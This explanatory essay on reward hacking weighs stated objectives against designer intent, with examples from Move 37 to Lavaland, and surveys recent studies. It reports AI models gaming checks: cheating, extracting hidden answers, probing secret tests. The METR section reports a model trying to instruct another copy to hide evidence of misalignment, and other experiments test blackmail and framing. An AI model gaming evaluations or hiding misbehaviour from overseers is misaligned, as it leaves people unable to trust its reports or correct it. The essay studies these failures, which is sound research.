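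Designers fix a stated objective before the search begins, and anyone can check the result against it. Intent is harder to check, because designers can revise it once they have seen the result. An engineer who receives Strassen's method and complains about its memory use may never have thought about memory before. If such complaints count, a search can fail a requirement that did not exist when it ran. Designers can also revise their intent to make the result look better, as when a team claims that a lucky by-product was its goal all along. Even honest people may leave too little evidence of what they meant; for example, nobody can now establish which version of problem 124 Erdős intended to ask.

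Another argument is that an optimizer that finds the highest score is not to blame, because it has done what its designers told it to do. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute behaviour such as flipping the Lego brick to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm might even make matters worse, since it can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. Anyone who blamed the algorithm for the flip would try to fix the algorithm when the task specification needs fixing.

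People who develop algorithms may welcome an unexpected way to maximize an objective. Researchers who use Atari games as a benchmark want to know whether a program can achieve a difficult objective, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that, for this purpose, it does not matter whether the program exploits a loophole. By that standard, the boat that outscored human players was a success. Exploiting a loophole becomes a problem when someone wants the race finished or the bricks stacked.

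### The case for intent

If the stated objective is the only standard, an optimizer that reaches its maximum under an exact check cannot fail. The recommender that gave up all its diversity and community well-being had the best possible score, so its designers could not have learned from the score that the objective needed changing. They could write a better objective for the next run, but their reason would be that they wanted something the first one left out. Correcting an objective therefore requires some appeal to intent, even from people who would rather judge results without it.

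Harm does not depend on what the designers wrote in the reward function. If an agent breaks a vase, the owner suffers the same loss whether or not the function mentioned the vase, and the owner may have had no say in what the function rewarded.

Fixing the objective in advance also protects less against abuse than it seems to. It keeps designers from judging the result by an intent they rewrote after the search, but a developer who wants to claim success can still write an objective so weak that success is guaranteed, such as the software specification "ensures true".

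The stated objective is a good standard for judging whether an optimizer or a checker worked, but finding that the objective itself was wrong requires comparing it with the designer's intent. The remaining problem is defining that intent precisely enough to make the comparison.

### Three meanings of intent

"Intent" can refer to what the designers had in mind when they wrote the objective, what they would endorse on seeing the result, or what their instruction would mean to a listener who knows the language and the usual purpose of such tasks. These meanings often agree, but they differ in the case of a famous move in the game of Go.

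In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview in which David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, recalls move 37 of the second game. Go players learn from an early age to play a move called a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Players were so shocked that they wondered whether the person operating the program had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the pattern the move created in the middle of the board. Players now consider such a move reasonable.

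Whether AlphaGo's Move 37 counts as a failure by the standard of designer's intent depends on how specifically that intent is described. Nobody at DeepMind had the move in mind, but it served their goal of winning. Designers use a search program largely because they can't picture the best solution themselves, so if intent meant their picture of how the program would play, every discovery would count as a failure.

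Whether designers endorse a result can depend on when they are asked. An expert asked to approve Move 37 might have refused when AlphaGo played it and approved it an hour later. The later program AlphaGo Zero raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Silver describes how, over 40 days of playing against itself, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which leading players now study. Designers can also endorse too readily, as the human evaluators did when the simulated hand only appeared to hold the object. Endorsement is therefore useful only if the designers know enough about the result, and they may not until much later.

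A competent listener would have seen that AlphaGo's Move 37 was acceptable, because anyone told to win a game of Go understands that every legal move is allowed, including moves that look strange. The move would have been acceptable even if AlphaGo had lost.

Flipping the brick counts as a failure on every reading, provided the listener hears enough of the instruction. Someone told only about the reward for raising the brick's bottom face would not know that the brick was meant to be stacked, but a listener who also knew about the larger reward for a finished stack would understand that grasping the brick was a step towards it.

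The engineer wanted speed but asked for a correct matrix multiplication procedure that used as few multiplications as possible. Strassen's method fits that request, but the engineer would not endorse it for small matrices, where it is slower. A mathematician who replied with it would still have understood the instruction correctly. Failing to mention that the method is slow for small matrices would be unhelpful, but it would not be gaming.

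| Result | What the designers had in mind | What they would endorse | What a competent listener would understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Fits, if they had winning in mind | Fits, once they have seen the game | Fits |
| Flipped brick | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit, given all the rewards |
| Strassen's method for small matrices | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Broken vase | No verdict if they never thought of the vase | Does not fit | Does not fit |

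In both the vase and Strassen examples, the score is accurate but omits something the designers cared about. Anyone asked to carry a box across a room knows not to break things on the way, but a listener would have to ask the engineer how large the matrices are.

This makes the competent listener the best of the three standards for deciding whether to call a result gaming. What the instruction conveys to such a listener is fixed before the search starts, so the designers cannot revise it to suit the result, but it still covers more than the written words. Endorsement is the better standard for deciding whether to use the result. For example, the engineer is right to reject Strassen's method even though it isn't a case of gaming.

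The word "competent" is the weak point. The engineer's colleagues might say that everyone in their office uses "few multiplications" as shorthand for speed, while a theorist would take the words literally. For a task nobody has attempted before, there may be no shared understanding to consult.

Dharna and colleagues note that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and harmful exploits, so looking at the process can't tell us which is which. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped brick on one spectrum, with no objective way to separate them. Their partial explanation is that ingenuity leads to welcome solutions if the specification is right and to gaming if it is wrong. But a specification is right only if the designers want the solutions that satisfy it, so this explanation already relies on intent. Asking what a listener would understand settles the clear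 cases at either end of the spectrum, but people can still disagree about those in the middle.

### The objective as evidence of intent

A middle position treats the stated objective as evidence, but not proof, of what the designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this position for robots and compares it to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In the same way, the robot would consider why the designer chose a particular reward.

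In the model, the designer chooses reward weights $\tilde w$ while thinking about a particular training environment $\tilde M$. If $w^*$ are the weights that express what the designer really wants, the probability of choosing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the course of action that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its relevant features, such as the number of steps on grass, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The designer is more likely to choose a reward that leads to truly good behaviour in the situations they considered. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

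The vase example shows how much the training environment matters. Suppose, as before, that a safe delivery is worth 10 to the designers, and that one that breaks the vase is worth 6 if they care about the vase and 10 if they do not. The designers could have chosen a reward that penalizes breaking vases, but they chose one that ignores vases. The robot starts out 90% confident that the designers care, and $\beta=1$.

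If the training room contained no vase, both rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, so the designers' choice is no evidence about whether they care about vases, and the robot's confidence that they do stays at 90%. If a vase stood on the quickest route in the training room, designers who cared about it would have chosen the reward that ignores vases only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for designers who did not care. The robot's confidence then falls to 24%, or to less than 1% if $\beta=2$. The same written reward can therefore amount to permission to break the vase if the training room had a vase on the quickest route, but not if it had no vase.

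Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer expects only dirt, grass and a target, and chooses a reward for reaching the target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava if that route is shorter. A second robot infers that many different weights on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so it doesn't rely on the weight it was given. It samples possible true rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them.

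In simple versions of the task, this robot reliably avoided the lava. When lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, the robot avoided exploiting this loophole by heading for a target that both sensors recognized. A harder version gave the robot no label for lava, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. The robot still did better than the literal one, though both did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the three known terrains and the reward depended on the result.

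The method has a drawback for discovery, because a robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The method would probably still have allowed Move 37, because the uncertainty concerns what the designers value, and they valued winning in training just as they did in Seoul. It is more likely to hinder a search for new algorithms, since a promising procedure may have properties that no earlier procedure had. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

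The inference can also go wrong if the true reward is not among those the robot considers. A robot asked for few multiplications could infer a wish for speed only if it could represent speed. The model also assumes that designers make random errors, but people who count multiplications out of habit make the same error every time.

Contracts between people have a similar gap, because no contract lists everything that both sides expect. In a dispute, courts often supply missing terms, such as a duty to take reasonable care. A removal firm that delivered the box but smashed the vase could not defend itself by pointing out that the contract mentioned only the box. Like the competent listener, a court goes beyond the written words without accepting whatever one side later claims to have meant. The court is also independent of both sides, whereas designers who decide for themselves whether their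 system gamed its objective have no such check on their memories.

### Systems that understand what was left out

The program that steered the circling boat had no information indicating that people race boats to finish. For such a program, the competent listener is only a hypothetical used to judge the instruction. A language model can be an actual listener and may correctly infer what a user left unsaid.

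Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, extend the idea of reward hacking from training to everyday use, which they call "userspace". A user's prompt $P$ conveys only part of the user's intent $I$, which includes assumptions that seem too obvious to mention and alternatives the user has already rejected. They say a model is hacking in userspace when it satisfies $P$ to the letter but violates $I$. For example, a user asks for a fast program and receives fast code that nobody can maintain. Another asks for tests that cover as much of the code as possible and receives tests that run every line but check nothing.

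Belenky and colleagues consider this the same failure as reward hacking in training, with the prompt as the proxy. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the category very wide. They define intent as the user's mental picture of the task but describe the failure as producing something the user would not have accepted, which is a standard of endorsement. A user who never thought about maintenance would still reject the unmaintainable code, and an engineer with small matrices would still reject Strassen's method, so both would count as hacking on this definition.

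The comparison also leaves open whether the model could have worked out $I$ from $P$. Two models might return the same useless tests, one because it misread the request and the other because it understood the request and took a shortcut. The user is equally badly off in both cases, but a clearer prompt should help the first model and may do little for the second, which already knew what the user wanted.

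It is hard to tell these two models apart from the outside. Belenky and colleagues trained a small program to detect hacks in transcripts of agents carrying out command-line tasks. When it could read the agents' written reasoning, it rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest transcript about 95% of the time. Without the reasoning, this fell to 62%, and a second version trained only on commands and their output reached 76%. The result suggests that actions alone can leave a good deal of doubt, although the agents in the hacked transcripts had been told to hack, so their reasoning may have been unusually revealing.

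Concealment is stronger evidence that a system understands what its overseers would object to. METR (2026), in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. Such an attempt is hard to explain unless the system in some way represents its overseers' likely objections. If it does, the defence that it only did what its designers told it to do is much weaker than it was for the boat.

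However, the system is not entirely responsible. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. A system that acts on its own idea of what people want may also be wrong. A developer who wants only four particular tests to pass, perhaps to get a demonstration working, would not want the model to rewrite the whole program. Holding the system to the stated objective protects users from this kind of second-guessing. Unlike a search program, a language model can also follow the instruction and mention the gap, as the helpful mathematician did, or ask before starting.

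### How METR scored cheating

The choice of standard can change a published measurement more than twentyfold. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because, on its usual set-up, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated.

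METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The definition draws on both standards, since disallowed strategies break written rules, while the "expected" constraints may include unwritten ones. In one of METR's examples, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

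| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as successes means accepting the recorded score. Few people would defend that for the extracted answer, because the model received credit for a task it had not solved. If the stated objective was to solve the task, the model fooled the checker, and judging by the stated objective gives the same verdict as judging by intent.

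The choice between the other two treatments depends on what people want to learn. Someone deciding whether to give the model a job wants to know how often it will do the job properly, so an attempt that ends in cheating counts as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of learns less from that attempt, because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the work without cheating. Discarding such attempts reflects this uncertainty, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

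METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Permission as part of the training

The label people give a behaviour can also affect a model directly if they include that label in its training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions to match a faulty checker instead of repairing the checker.

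In their main coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B only on solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. A model trained on these solutions in the ordinary way learned to hard-code. Other models saw the same solutions with an added instruction that asked for hard-coding, such as a request for code that works on the provided test case and fails on all other inputs. When the researchers later removed the instruction, these models hard-coded less and wrote correct programs more often than the ordinarily trained model. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training.

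The training data contained the same programs under both prompts, but the programs violated the request in the ordinary prompt and fulfilled the one in the altered prompt. Instructions unrelated to hard-coding worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt. However, the benefit can depend on small details of wording. In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

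These models learned by imitating fixed examples, whereas Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Shallow Beliefs*. Their experiment built on one first run at Anthropic. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect, so that a correct solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to pass anyway: ending the program before the tests ran, and hard-coding the expected outputs.

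Some runs also included one of two texts permitting the model to hack. One changed the stated objective by making passing the grading script the model's only goal, with the task description "serving merely as a guide". The other told the model what the designers would endorse. It asked the model to hack whenever it could, explained that this would help the researchers understand their environments, and called it aligned behaviour.

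Jose and Stastny then tested for harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged the results with eight ratings from a broader automated audit. Compared with models that had not learned to hack, those that had learned to hack without permission scored worse, and those that had learned to hack with permission scored about the same. The effect was small on some measures. Without the blackmail test, the average was 0.298 for models that hacked without permission and 0.265 for the original model.

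Before reinforcement learning began, Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's general opinion of hacking by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. One was a magazine article that retold the story of the circling boat and called the boat "the best kind of teacher". The model then described hacking favourably, even when another model argued against it. But after reinforcement learning using prompts that gave no permission to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

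The blackmail test inflates this comparison, because the documents alone had raised the model's score on it from about 0 to 0.9. Excluding that test, reinforcement learning raised the average by 0.134 for the model given the documents and by 0.033 for the model without them. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour. A favourable opinion of hacking in general therefore did not have the same effect as permission to hack in the specific task.

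Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report contrary evidence in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the smaller model Olmo-7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a ban on hacking to a request for it, and it learned to hack under all six. The highest rates of harmful behaviour on the blackmail and framing tests came from prompts meant to prevent it. They ran each version only once, and later found that one of their settings may reduce the harmful behaviour they were trying to measure. The results are a reason to doubt that permission helps every model, but they do not show that it makes models worse.

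Where permission helps, the reason may be that a model rewarded for ignoring a request learns to disregard what people want, while a model rewarded for the same act with permission learns only to follow an unusual instruction. This would fit the view that gaming depends on what an instruction conveys, though none of these experiments tests this explanation directly. Permission also doesn't improve the work. Jose and Stastny's grading script accepted programs that solved nothing, however the prompt described them, and a robot with permission to break vases would still leave the owner with a broken vase.
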